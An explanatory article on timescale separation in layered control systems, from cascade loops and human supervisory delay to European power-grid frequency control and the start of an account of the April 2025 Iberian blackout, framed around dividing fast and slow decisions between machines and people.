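# Timescale separation in hierarchical control, and whether it can divide authority between AI and people

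## Nested control loops and why their speeds are kept apart

Hierarchical control runs a machine or an industrial process with several controllers arranged in layers. The bottom layer acts directly on the equipment, often many times a second. Each layer above it acts less often and sets a target for the layer below. Power grids work this way, from generators that react to a frequency change within seconds up to planners who schedule the next day. In an airliner, a fast control loop steadies the aircraft while slower loops above it hold an altitude or follow a route. Timescale separation is the design rule that each loop should run several times faster than the loop above it, so that the two do not disturb each other.

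In most such systems, automatic controllers run the bottom layers and people work near the top, because people are slow. The arrangement is an appealing template for AI, in which AI would make the fast decisions and people the slow ones. Engineers developed it for a narrower purpose, to keep tanks from overflowing and motors from shaking, and the speed ratio is one of several conditions that make it work. Those conditions are fairly exact, and some can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

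### Feedback, cascades and three ways to command a loop

A feedback loop repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference. Skogestad's review *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023) defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay close to their target values, or setpoints. The physical process under control, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a house, is called the plant.

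In a house heated by a boiler and radiators, a single thermostat that switches the boiler on and off does a mediocre job. Heat has to pass through the water and the radiators to reach the room, so by the time the thermometer registers any warmth, the radiators already hold too much heat. A better design, which engineers call a cascade, uses two loops. The inner loop measures the water temperature and adjusts the burner every few seconds to hold it at a target. The outer loop measures the room temperature and sets that target every few minutes. If the gas pressure drops, the inner loop opens the burner valve further before the room cools, so the outer loop doesn't need to correct for the change in pressure.

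NPTEL's *Cascade Control*, a set of Indian university course notes, warns that a cascade has little or no advantage unless the inner process is fast. The notes add that a long dead time in the inner process is especially likely to spoil the benefit. They recommend tuning the inner loop first, closing it, and then designing the outer loop around the result. *Analysis of Multiloop Vehicular Control Systems* (McRuer, Ashkenas and Pass, 1964) similarly analysed an aircraft's control system by closing one loop after another.

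The outer loop can command the inner one through three channels.

- A setpoint is a target value: hold the water at 55 °C. The inner loop pursues it continuously.
- A limit is a boundary that the inner loop may not cross, whatever its setpoint: never heat the water above 75 °C. It does nothing on most days, and when it does act it overrides everything else.
- A mode is the rule of behaviour that the controller currently follows, chosen from a fixed list: heating, hot water for the taps, frost protection, off.

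Modes cause more confusion than setpoints do. In frost-protection mode, the boiler stays off when the living room is at 12 °C, because it only has to keep the pipes from freezing. If an occupant turns the dial up to 21 °C, the room stays cold because the controller is not using that setpoint.

The choice of which quantity gets a setpoint also matters. Skogestad gives the example of a marathon runner, whose race plan could fix either speed or heart rate. On flat ground the two plans lead to much the same pace, but uphill the runner has to slow down to keep the same heart rate.

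A control loop's bandwidth is roughly how fast a change it can follow or correct. Its control authority is how far it can move the plant. A 10-kilowatt boiler cannot keep a house warm if the house is losing 15 kilowatts, however quick the boiler's controller is.

### How much faster is fast enough

A water tank is a simple example. Let y be the height of the water above its target, in millimetres, and let x be the net flow into the tank, in millimetres of level per second, so that y' = x. An inner loop adjusts the valve to bring the flow to a setpoint r, following the rule x' = (r - x)/T. A larger time constant T means a slower loop. After T seconds the flow has moved 63% of the way to the setpoint, and after 4T seconds 98%. The outer loop measures the level and sets r = -k y, an outflow proportional to the excess. If the flow reached r immediately, the outer loop would correct the level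 with a time constant of 1/k.

The speed ratio between the two loops is then N = 1/(kT). Substituting one equation into the other gives

T y'' + y' + k y = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Its damping ratio, the number that decides whether the weight swings past its resting place, is the square root of N divided by 2. At a damping ratio of 1 or more there is no overshoot. Here is what happens with T = 10 seconds and a level that starts 100 mm too high:

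| Speed ratio N | Outer gain k (per second) | Damping ratio | Overshoot past the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.58 | none |
| 4 | 0.025 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 4 mm |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 16 mm |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 44 mm |

Raising k further once N is below 4 gains very little. The swings die away with a time constant of 2T, 20 seconds here, whatever k is, because the inner loop limits how fast the system settles. Going from N = 1 to N = 0.25 makes the swings larger, but they die away no sooner.

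Skogestad gets his minimum ratio of 4 from the same equation, and from the simpler observation that after four time constants the inner loop has nearly finished carrying out one instruction when the next arrives. He cites textbooks that ask for at least 4 or at least 5, and says the layers start to interact and resonate at a ratio of about 3 or less. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) also uses 5 as the minimum. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a range of 3 to 10.

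A ratio of 4 already removes the overshoot, but a ratio of 10 leaves a margin for real equipment, which drifts. If a sticky valve doubles T and some change in the tank makes the outer loop twice as aggressive, N falls by a factor of four. A system that started at 4 ends up at 1, with 16% overshoot, while one that started at 10 ends up at 2.5, with less than 2%. Skogestad recommends 10 for this reason, but notes that every layer uses up some of the available time. With an inner loop of one second and a ratio of 10 at each step, the fourth layer has a time constant of about 17 minutes.

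The ratio also measures how much the inner loop helps. Suppose a jump in supply pressure adds an extra 1 mm per second to the tank. With no inner loop and k = 0.01, the level climbs to 100 mm above target, where the outer loop requests an equal outflow. With an inner loop at N = 10, the level peaks at about 8 mm above target and then returns to target.

The tank equation can swing badly but never become unstable, whereas slightly more complex systems can. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) analyzes a cascade in which each controller also accumulates past error, as most industrial controllers do. With all the gains set to 1, each loop would be stable on its own, but the pair is unstable when both run at the same speed. Running the inner loop twice as fast restores stability, though the system still oscillates for a while. The paper instead proposes adding a term to the inner controller that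 compensates for the movement of its target, which lets the two loops run at the same speed. The designer then has to know how the inner loop's resting point depends on the outer variable, which is usually known in a cascade. Timescale separation is therefore one way to make two loops work together, and its great advantage is that each designer needs to know little about the other loop.

Sometimes the physics of a system already separates the speeds of its loops. *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022) gives the example of an electric motor, where the current in the coils changes far more quickly than the heavy rotor can change speed, so a current loop inside a speed loop is fast without any special effort. Nothing comparable guarantees a gap in speed between a person and a computer program, although there usually is one at the moment.

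### A slow person in the outer loop

Skogestad points out that the inner loop's lag acts like a delay in the outer loop. A human supervisor adds a further delay, the time it takes to notice a reading, understand it, decide and act. If the valve had no lag, only the person's delay D would remain. The level would then follow y' = -k y(t - D), where the correction at any moment depends on the level D seconds earlier.

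This system is stable only if kD is below pi/2, about 1.57. At that boundary, the level swings with a period of exactly four delays. The operator opens the drain widest one delay after the level peaks, which is a quarter of a cycle late. By then the level is already falling through its target, and the operator drains it into the next trough. Each swing is the same size as the last, and with any larger k the swings grow. To avoid oscillation altogether, kD has to stay below about 0.37.

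If the person in the loop takes 60 seconds to respond, the gain k has to stay below 0.026 per second. Even at the edge of instability, the person cannot correct an error with a time constant much under 40 seconds, and correcting it without oscillating takes a time constant of more than 160 seconds. A disturbance that lasts ten seconds ends 50 seconds before the first correction takes effect, so a correction made anyway is itself a new disturbance. Nimmo's *What is a supervisory system?* describes operators who adjusted controller setpoints by hand during the start-up of a polymer process, and who often overcompensated and upset the process again. The early process computers of the 1970s took over this job, and changed only the setpoints.

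People who work with a delay tend to find the safe strategy without any mathematics. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a time lag between an operator's hand controls and a remote mechanical arm. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement without feedback, then stopped and waited to see the result before making the next. Slowing down kept the task stable, and the time it took then depended on how far they could go in each movement.

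Slowing down works for a plant that stays put while the operator waits, but some plants run away. An upright broom falls faster the further it leans, and a reactor that heats up may react faster and heat up more. Suppose the error in such a plant grows by a factor of 2.7 every τ seconds when nobody intervenes. With a proportional correction of gain k applied after a delay D, the equation becomes y' = y/τ - k y(t - D), and the correction can stabilise the plant only if D is shorter than τ. The gain must be large enough to overcome the growth and small enough to avoid the oscillation that the delay causes, and the range of gains that meet both requirements shrinks as D grows. For τ = 10 seconds and a delay of 5 seconds, any k between 0.10 and 0.25 works. With a delay of 9 seconds the range is 0.10 to 0.12, and at 10 seconds no gain works. A controller that also uses the rate of change can tolerate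 a somewhat longer delay, and one that predicts the plant's behaviour can tolerate a longer one still, provided its model is good. The person who needs 60 seconds has no realistic chance of stabilising this plant by any of these methods, because the error grows about 400-fold in that time.

### Why so many systems come in layers

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave a general account of layered systems, not limited to engineering, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His central idea is near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions are much stronger within its parts than between them. Simon's example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with good but imperfect insulation between its rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures vary widely at first, the cubicles within each room reach about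 the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

He draws two propositions from this. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. So once each room has evened out internally, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the slow changes in the building. A slow supervisor can therefore work from a few summary readings and ignore the detail, which is a large part of why people can manage layered systems. But this works only after the rooms have evened out. During the first hours a single thermometer gives the temperature of one cubicle, and a supervisor who takes it for the temperature of the room will be wrong.

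Simon extended the pattern to organisations, where he thought departments play much the same role as walls. He also thought it probable that, as is generally believed, executives higher up plan over longer horizons. He held that very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, though those found in nature often are. He left open whether we can understand the world because it is layered, or whether it only appears layered because we fail to observe or understand the parts that are not.

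Singular perturbation theory is the mathematical treatment of systems with fast and slow parts. It first treats the fast part as infinitely fast, so that it always sits at its resting value. In the tank, this means setting x = r, which leaves y' = -k y, a simple decay. The next step is to hold the slow variable fixed and check that the fast part settles. If each part is stable on its own, the coupled system is also stable, provided the speed gap is wide enough. The gap is expressed as ε = 1/N, so Skogestad's rule of thumb of 4 to 10 corresponds to an ε between 0.25 and 0.1. The theorems show that the system is stable for some small enough ε, but determining whether a particular machine's ε is small enough takes further work.

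Skogestad notes that essentially all large systems in practice use separate layers joined by setpoints. People often make the decisions above the lowest layer. Academics often propose a single large controller that optimises everything at once, Skogestad reports, but he sees little economic benefit in it unless the time scales overlap. He concedes that layering fits some cases badly, such as a batch process, which never reaches the steady state that the upper layer's model assumes.

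In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) describe a stack of three layers that they find in robots, spacecraft and nervous systems. The decision layer is the slowest and handles logic, such as which places to visit and in what order. The trajectory layer turns those decisions into a path. The feedback layer is the fastest and follows the path using simple, rigid rules, because it must act too quickly for anything complicated. Their opening example is the Apollo guidance scheme, in which guidance sends a reference path down to control and receives the tracking error in return.

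Each layer relies on assumptions about what the layers below it can do. In one worked example, a small wheeled robot has to visit the centre of a square arena and then its upper right corner. The decision layer divides the floor into a 14-by-14 grid and picks a sequence of cells, assuming that the robot can carry out any such sequence. The trajectory layer draws a smooth path through those cells using a simplified model of the robot, and the feedback layer drives the robot along it. The real robot will stray from the path, so the planner needs a limit on how far. The example assumes at most 0.05 units in each direction, in an arena two units wide, and the planner tightens its boundaries to allow for this. The plan is safe as long as the robot stays within that limit, which the planning layer cannot guarantee.

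Matni and colleagues acknowledge that their basic derivation leaves out noise and uncertainty in the model. They also acknowledge that they have no quantitative method for deciding how many layers a system should have or what information should pass between them. Using a control diagram to determine how authority should be divided would require more than control theory can currently provide, even for robots.

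### Supervisory control

Supervisory control, which explicitly puts a person at the top of the control hierarchy, began with the problem of signal delay. A person on Earth cannot steer a mechanical arm on the moon in real time because a signal takes about two and a half seconds to go there and back. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed giving the remote machine enough control to carry out a stretch of the task on its own, with the person on Earth supplying the goals. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of the following decades developing this into a general theory. His strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, describes a cascade with a person as the outer loop: one or more people program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually,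 while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" with the process.

The work of a person supervising an automated system also has timescale separation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory study of air defence, describes Sheridan's division of this work into five functions in three nested loops. Monitoring is the innermost loop and runs continuously. In the middle loop, which runs less often, the person intervenes and then usually returns to teaching, which means giving the computer a new goal or program. In the outermost and slowest loop, the person learns from experience and uses it in the next round of planning.

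Sheridan also ranked automation on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. If an operator needs 60 seconds to respond but has only 20 seconds to veto, level 6 is in practice the same as level 7.

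Operators of the Patriot missile system can switch it from a semi-automatic to an automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for the semi-automatic mode. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot batteries successfully engaged such missiles in the automatic mode with an operator monitoring. They also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. A fast computer does not prevent such errors. If the display shows the computer's mistaken label, watching it gives the operator no reason to object.

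Making people supervisors creates problems that a speed ratio doesn't measure. Hawley and colleagues group these into loss of situational awareness (the operator no longer has a current picture of what is going on) and decay of skill. They cite an argument by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that designers should weigh the need for active human participation even where full automation would perform better on paper. They also cite the psychologist Neville Moray's 1990 complaint that there is no adequate theory of how to allocate functions between people and machines, a gap that allocation by speed might seem to fill.

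### Four questions for every case

The algebra and the history suggest what to ask about any system in which a machine makes the fast decisions and someone or something else makes the slow ones.

1. How much faster is the inner loop than the outer one, and than the disturbance it has to correct?
2. Through which channel does the outer loop command it: a setpoint, a limit, a mode, or something looser?
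3. What bounds the inner loop's worst action before the outer loop acts?
4. What does the outer loop see, and can it still change course in time?

A control loop has to be fast relative to both the loop that supervises it and the disturbances it is meant to correct. A controller ten times faster than its supervisor still can't correct a disturbance that is a hundred times faster than the controller.

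The channel determines how much the outer loop can leave unspecified. Anyone who sets a water temperature can check afterwards whether the water reached it. Selecting a mode requires remembering the whole rule of behaviour that its name stands for. Looser instructions leave more to the inner loop's interpretation, and the mathematics above does not cover them.

The worst action can often be bounded by multiplying how fast the inner loop can change the system by how long the operator takes to step in. If the inlet pipe can raise the tank by at most 2 mm per second, and an operator will step in within 60 seconds, a valve that fails wide open adds at most 120 mm. That is safe if the tank has 150 mm to spare below the rim, but with only 100 mm it could overflow, and a narrower pipe would help as much as a quicker operator. Slow oversight can therefore be safe where control authority is small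 or where harm builds up gradually. This calculation doesn't help with an action that does all its damage at once, such as a missile launch, so the bound there has to come from limiting whether the inner loop may act at all.

The tank's fill rate also determines when the outer loop must be alerted. With the valve wide open, the level rises 2 mm per second, so an alarm at 100 mm above target leaves 25 seconds before the level reaches the rim at 150 mm. An operator who needs 60 seconds to respond needs the alarm at 30 mm.

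## Keeping a power grid at its set frequency, from seconds to days

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The grid's frequency shows how good the match is. European grids run at 50 Hz, meaning the voltage goes through 50 cycles every second, and their large generators turn in step with one another. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the rotating machines, so they slow down together and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. In the terms of the first section, the plant is the connected grid, which may span a continent, and its setpoint is a single frequency, 50 Hz in Europe.

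A grid company runs the high-voltage lines in each area, usually a country, and is responsible for balancing supply and demand there. Its operators work around the clock in a control room. Suppose that a 1,000 MW power station disconnects without warning. Several layers of control respond, most of them slower than the one before. *Rethinking Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Kërçi, Vaca and colleagues, 2026) dates this structure to the late 1920s and puts the difference in speed between layers at roughly a factor of ten. Spare capacity comes in standard reserve products, each with a deadline for full delivery. The table below lists four European deadlines from the paper.

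| Layer | Full effect | What it measures | What it commands | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | immediate | nothing | nothing | physics |
| Primary control (frequency containment reserve) | 30 seconds | frequency at each power station | the station's own valves | a governor in each station |
| Secondary control (automatic restoration reserve) | 5 minutes | frequency and cross-border flows | setpoints of selected stations | one controller per area |
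| Manual restoration reserve | 12.5 minutes | the remaining imbalance | extra output from chosen stations | operators |
| Replacement reserve | up to an hour | reserves already in use | further output from chosen stations | operators |
| Time correction | the next day | accumulated clock error | the frequency setpoint | a fixed rule |
| Day-ahead commitment | the next day | forecasts and bids | which stations run | optimisation programs and station owners |
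| Planning | a year or more | records of past imbalances | the size of the reserves | engineers and regulators |

### Inertia: six seconds to 49 Hz

In the first moments the missing 1,000 MW comes from the kinetic energy of the generators that are still turning. That energy grows with the square of their speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. If the machines store an energy E at frequency f, and the shortfall in power is P, the frequency changes at the rate

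df/dt = -P f / (2E).

If a grid's machines store 150 GW-seconds, they could in principle replace the lost gigawatt for 150 seconds. The formula gives a fall of 1 × 50 / (2 × 150), or about 0.17 Hz per second. If nothing else responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz after about six seconds, when the machines have released only 4% of their energy. A loss of 3 GW would take the same grid to 49 Hz in two seconds.

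Nobody measures or decides anything at this layer. An operator who needs 60 seconds to respond is too slow for the smaller fault, which allows six. People can influence those six seconds only by arranging beforehand how much rotating mass is on the grid and what will react when it slows down.

### Primary control: a response without messages

Each power station that supplies primary reserve has a governor, a controller that measures the frequency and opens the steam or water valve in proportion to any fall. Engineers call this proportional rule droop, expressed as the percentage fall in frequency that would move a generator from zero to full output. On a 50 Hz grid, a droop of 5% corresponds to a fall of 2.5 Hz, so a fall of 0.067 Hz adds about 2.7% of capacity, or 13 MW from a 500 MW generator.

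The combined response of all the stations determines where the frequency settles. Continental Europe plans for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, and its primary reserve must be fully active once the frequency is 0.2 Hz off target, which gives 15,000 MW of response per hertz. After a loss of 1,000 MW, the frequency settles about 0.067 Hz (1,000/15,000) below the 50 Hz target, at 49.93 Hz. In practice it settles slightly higher, because many electric motors draw less power when they turn more slowly.

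Droop control deliberately leaves the frequency a little low. If two governors both tried to restore exactly 50 Hz, and one measured 0.01 Hz too high, that one would keep closing its valve while the other kept opening its own. Under droop, each station sets its share of the work according to the frequency, which all of them can measure, so they can divide the work without communicating.

The EU's grid operation rules, published on EUR-Lex, require half of the primary reserve to arrive within 15 seconds of a frequency deviation of 0.2 Hz or more, and all of it within 30 seconds. No single unit may hold more than 5% of the continental total, so that losing one has little effect. Batteries and other suppliers with limited energy must be able to sustain a full response for at least 15 minutes, which gives the slower layers time to take over.

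Steam takes time to reach the turbine after a valve opens, so the frequency can fall past its settling point before it recovers. If the extra power follows the governors with a time constant T of 2 seconds, the frequency obeys the same kind of equation as the water tank in the first section. The speed ratio N is now M/(KT), where M is the energy that the machines release per hertz (6,000 MW-seconds here) and K is the 15,000 MW per hertz of governor response. This makes N only 0.2. The frequency drops about 0.17 Hz within two seconds, more than twice as far as its resting point, and swings back and forth before it settles. With ten times as much stored energy, N is 2, and the frequency never falls more than 0.071 Hz below target.

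The rotating machines thus provide much of the gap in speed between the frequency and the valves. Losing that gap is a practical worry because solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add no inertia unless designed to. Syed (2018), in *Enhanced Frequency Control for Greater Decentralisation and Distributed Operation of Power Systems*, calls the resulting fall in inertia a major challenge for conventional frequency control.

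### Secondary control: finding the area that caused the problem

Governors all over the continent have now raised their output because of a fault in one country. Secondary control, also known as automatic generation control, moves the burden back to where it belongs. Each area has a single controller that reads the frequency and the power flowing over the area's borders and computes one number, the area control error:

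error = K_area × (f - 50) + (actual exports - scheduled exports).

K_area is the area's share of the response per hertz. Suppose the area that lost the station accounts for a tenth of the total, or 1,500 MW per hertz. When the frequency is 0.067 Hz low, the area's governors have added 100 MW, and the other 900 MW arrives as unplanned imports. The area's error is -100 - 900 = -1,000 MW, which matches the lost generation. For the rest of the continent, the first term is -900 MW and the second is +900 MW, the amount those areas export beyond their plans. Their error is zero, so their secondary controllers do nothing.

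Each controller works from a few measurements at its own borders, and only the controller in the area with the fault acts. Syed calls this "responsibilisation". The calculation depends on a good estimate of K_area, which Kërçi and colleagues describe as hard to quantify, but they say this has caused no particular trouble. The controllers integrate, which means they add up the error over time and keep adjusting until it is gone. As the frequency returns to 50 Hz, the governors close their valves again and the primary reserve is free for the next fault.

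The *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), agreed by the continental grid companies, requires this controller to update its setpoints at least every five seconds. The power stations that follow it must start changing their output within 30 seconds, and the full reserve takes five minutes, ten times as long as the primary layer. The damage the controller can do has a fairly clear limit, because it can move only the reserve assigned to it. If an area holds 1,000 MW of automatic reserve and a software fault calls on all of it at once, the effect is no worse than the lost power station, and the governors can contain it.

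In normal mode, the controller uses the whole formula. It can also correct only the frequency or only the border flows, and in manual mode an operator enters a measurement or an output by hand. In frozen mode, the controller still calculates the error but leaves the setpoints unchanged, so an operator who forgets the mode sees a live error value that the controller isn't correcting. The error accumulated before the freeze may no longer match the real imbalance, so the policy recommends considering a reset of that sum before returning to normal mode.

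### Manual reserve and the telephone

After some minutes, an operator orders other stations to raise their output so that the automatic reserve can return to its starting point. This manual restoration reserve must reach full output within 12.5 minutes, and replacement reserve may take up to an hour. Simpson-Porco (2023), in *Hierarchical Power System Control using Fast Inverter-Based Resources*, writes that the purpose of this tertiary layer is to re-optimise all generation at minimum cost.

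The factor of ten does not hold here. Manual reserve is only 2.5 times slower than automatic reserve, and replacement reserve is about five times slower than manual. These ratios compare deadlines for full delivery, which are not quite time constants, but 2.5 is still below the minimum ratio of 4 from the first section. The layers probably don't interfere with each other because the operator doesn't correct continuously. Ordering a block of power and waiting for it is closer to the move-and-wait strategy of Ferrell's remote-arm operators, and the automatic controller covers the imbalance during the wait.

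Simpson-Porco attributes the slowness of conventional frequency control to slow turbines, a deliberate preference for robustness over performance, and the fact that a grid with plenty of inertia doesn't need fast rebalancing. Where those conditions change, engineers may want fewer layers, and Kërçi and colleagues argue for removing two of them.

Ireland already runs its grid without automatic generation control. Operators hold the frequency within 0.2 Hz of target by issuing dispatch instructions by hand, and Kërçi and colleagues show how a better fast layer helps them. On 27 January 2024, Ireland's wind farms ran for three hours with governors that ignored any deviation under 0.2 Hz, and for three hours with governors that ignored only those under 0.015 Hz. The frequency was visibly steadier in the second period. With settings like the second, operators spend less time on manual instructions.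 Wind speed and demand may have differed between the two periods, so the comparison is rough, but any good inner loop would be expected to steady the frequency in this way.

If the frequency stays off target in continental Europe, grid operators coordinate by phone in stages. Stage 1 begins when the deviation has exceeded 0.05 Hz for 15 minutes or 0.1 Hz for five. One of two coordination centres then identifies the areas with an error above 375 MW in the harmful direction and calls their control rooms to ask what went wrong, what they have done about it and when it will take effect. Stage 2 begins at 20 minutes for the smaller deviation and 10 for the larger. Other grid companies, including those of France, Spain, Italy and Switzerland, then join a conference call to agree on who will help, and the coordination centre decides if necessary. With the lost station and a failed secondary controller,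 the frequency would stay 0.067 Hz low, so the first call would come after 15 minutes.

### Correcting the clocks and scheduling tomorrow

Some ovens and bedside clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the mains. Five minutes at 49.93 Hz makes them lose 0.4 seconds, and these small errors add up. Every day at 10 a.m., one grid company compares the grid's accumulated time with the official time. If they differ by more than 20 seconds, all the secondary controllers on the continent get a new setpoint for the whole of the next day, 50.01 Hz if the clocks are slow or 49.99 Hz if they are fast. A day at 50.01 Hz recovers about 17 seconds. If the notice doesn't arrive, the controllers use 50 Hz. The company may choose a larger correction only when the error exceeds 60 seconds.

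The other daily task is to decide which power stations will run. A large thermal station may need hours to heat up and can't run below some minimum output, so someone has to decide in advance whether to run it. Suppose power from a gas-fired station costs €20 per MWh more than power from a coal station with spare capacity, and the gas station can't run below 100 MW. Keeping the gas station on through eight hours of low demand costs an extra 20 × 100 × 8 = €16,000. Shutting it down overnight therefore saves money if a restart costs €10,000, but not if it costs €20,000.

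Optimisation programs help choose which power stations run in each hour, because a hundred stations that can each be on or off in each of 24 hours allow 2^2400 schedules, and the stations also share power lines with limited capacity. In the organised electricity markets of the United States, the market operator's software selects stations a day ahead from their bids, and another program then recomputes their outputs about every five minutes during the day. In most of Europe, an auction algorithm matches bids for the next day and determines the trade between countries. The owners then schedule their own stations, usually with their own software. The resulting cross-border trades become the scheduled exports in the secondary controller's formula, so the slow layer again controls the fast one through a setpoint.

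Planning works on a longer cycle. At least once a year, the grid companies recalculate how much primary reserve the continent needs, aiming for it to run short no more than once in 20 years. All the region's regulators must approve the rules for this calculation, according to Luxembourg's energy regulator, ILR (2025). The planners can also check how well the faster layers have done. The continental target allows the frequency to be more than 0.05 Hz off for up to 15,000 minutes a year, about ten days. Kërçi and colleagues report 15,389 minutes in 2023, the first year above the target, and attribute the long decline in frequency quality mainly to Europe's relatively lax requirements for governors.

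### Load shedding, the last limit

All the layers described above can fail to stop a fall in frequency, most plausibly when the grid breaks into pieces. The continental reserve of 3,000 MW is divided in proportion to each area's size, and a region that breaks away keeps only its own share. For Spain and Portugal that is around 300 to 400 MW, according to Kërçi and colleagues. If the frequency keeps falling, relays, which are automatic switches at substations, disconnect whole districts when it reaches a preset value. This is called load shedding, and it is a limit in the sense used in the first section.

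The stages are in the law. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) gives these values, with demand as a percentage of the national total:

| Area | First stage | Demand cut there | Last mandatory stage | Total cut by then | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49 Hz | 5% | 48 Hz | 45% | 6 |
| Nordic countries | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 5% | 48 Hz | 30% | 2 |
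| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz | 5% | 48 Hz | 50% | 4 |
| Ireland | 48.85 Hz | 6% | 48.5 Hz | 60% | 6 |

A continental grid company could meet its requirements by cutting 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 49 Hz and another 8% at each further drop of 0.2 Hz, down to 48 Hz. No step may cut more than 10% of demand, which limits the harm one relay setting can do.

In the grid with 150 GW-seconds, suppose that demand is 25,000 MW and that no other layer has responded to the lost station. The frequency reaches 49 Hz after six seconds, and the first stage cuts 1,250 MW. That exceeds the missing 1,000 MW, so the frequency stops falling and rises at about 0.04 Hz per second. Without the cut, it would have reached 48 Hz six seconds later. No operator approves the disconnection, and there would be no time to ask one. People made the decision earlier, when legislators set the percentages and engineers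 at the grid companies chose the districts and listed the high-priority users to spare. European rules forbid any deliberate delay beyond the operating time of the relays and circuit breakers.

Those engineers had to decide in advance who would lose power so that the rest could keep it, a choice no optimiser could make for them in the moment. They could decide calmly because the event is simple to describe beforehand. The frequency alone is enough to trigger the right action, whatever caused it to fall. Other dangers are harder to reduce to one number. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was so different because it involved a local voltage problem, which an operator may miss while the frequency looks normal.

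### Who runs the slow layers

The grid only partly fits the usual picture of machines in the fast layers and people in the slow ones. Automatic controllers handle the first five minutes, and operators take over for roughly the next hour. A program again does most of the work of day-ahead scheduling, although a person would have hours to think about it. The time correction is also slow enough for a person to handle, but the rule requires no decision while the error is below 60 seconds. People have a large role again at the yearly scale, where they argue over how much reserve to buy.

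Governors are automatic because people are too slow, but scheduling went to software because of the number of combinations. Even the manual layer is partly computed, since an operator who activates reserve usually chooses from offers that software has already sorted by price. The operator mostly judges whether the computed answer still fits the situation, for example whether the measurement feeding the secondary controller is wrong and somebody should freeze the controller, or whether a forecast error will grow or cancel out. In Stage 1, an operator who doubts that the planned measures will suffice can ask the coordination centre to go to Stage 2 without waiting for the timer.

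The operator's other job is to prepare for faults. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the law behind most of the reserve rules above, a grid in its normal state must be able to return to safe limits after any fault on a list drawn up in advance. An area that lacks more than 20% of its reserve for over 30 minutes, with no means to replace it, puts the grid in an alert state even if the power supply and frequency are normal. An hour before a power station fails, an operator can still start another station or buy more reserve, but in the first six seconds after the failure there is no time to do either.

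Grid companies also have legal power over equipment that they don't own. Under the text on EUR-Lex, they can require power stations and consumers to change their output or consumption in circumstances that include exhausted restoration reserves and an alert state caused by too little reserve. In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, they must do so when an area's error has exceeded a quarter of the reference loss (750 MW on the continent) for more than 30 consecutive minutes and they don't expect help from their neighbours to reduce it enough. In the example, if the secondary controller and the phone calls had both failed to reduce the 1,000 MW shortfall, the grid company would have to order other stations to produce more or customers to use less about half an hour after the station went down.

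## The Iberian blackout of April 2025, where manual voltage control was too slow

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and some Spanish regions had no power for 16 hours. The frequency controls described above had little to correct until the last few seconds, because the problem was voltage. Operators in Spain controlled voltage partly by hand, while automatic relays could disconnect a power plant within a second.

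ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. The panel published its final report in March 2026, and the accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by overvoltage.

### What a protection relay does

A protection relay measures the current or voltage at one piece of equipment, such as a line, a transformer or a solar farm, and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set value. Too much current can melt a conductor, and too much voltage can break down insulation, often before an operator could read an alarm.

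*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) describes how an overvoltage relay works. A timer starts when the voltage reaches a pickup value, for example 110% of normal, and the breaker opens after a preset delay unless the voltage first falls below a reset level. If the reset level is 98% of pickup, the voltage has to drop below 107.8% of normal to reset the timer. The delays in the study range from zero to one second.

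Engineers give neighbouring relays different delays, a practice called time grading. Suppose a tree falls on a line and causes a short circuit. A very large current flows towards the fault through every relay on the way. The nearest relay trips with no added delay, and its breaker interrupts the current within about 0.1 seconds. The next relay upstream measures the same current but has a delay of, say, 0.4 seconds. The current has normally stopped by then, so the timer resets and customers on the upstream line keep their power. If the first breaker sticks, the second relay trips after its delay and clears the fault, but more people lose power.

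Time grading works because the first trip removes the condition that would cause the second. In Spain, an overvoltage relay that disconnected one power plant could instead raise the voltage at neighbouring plants, making their relays more likely to trip too.

### Voltage and reactive power

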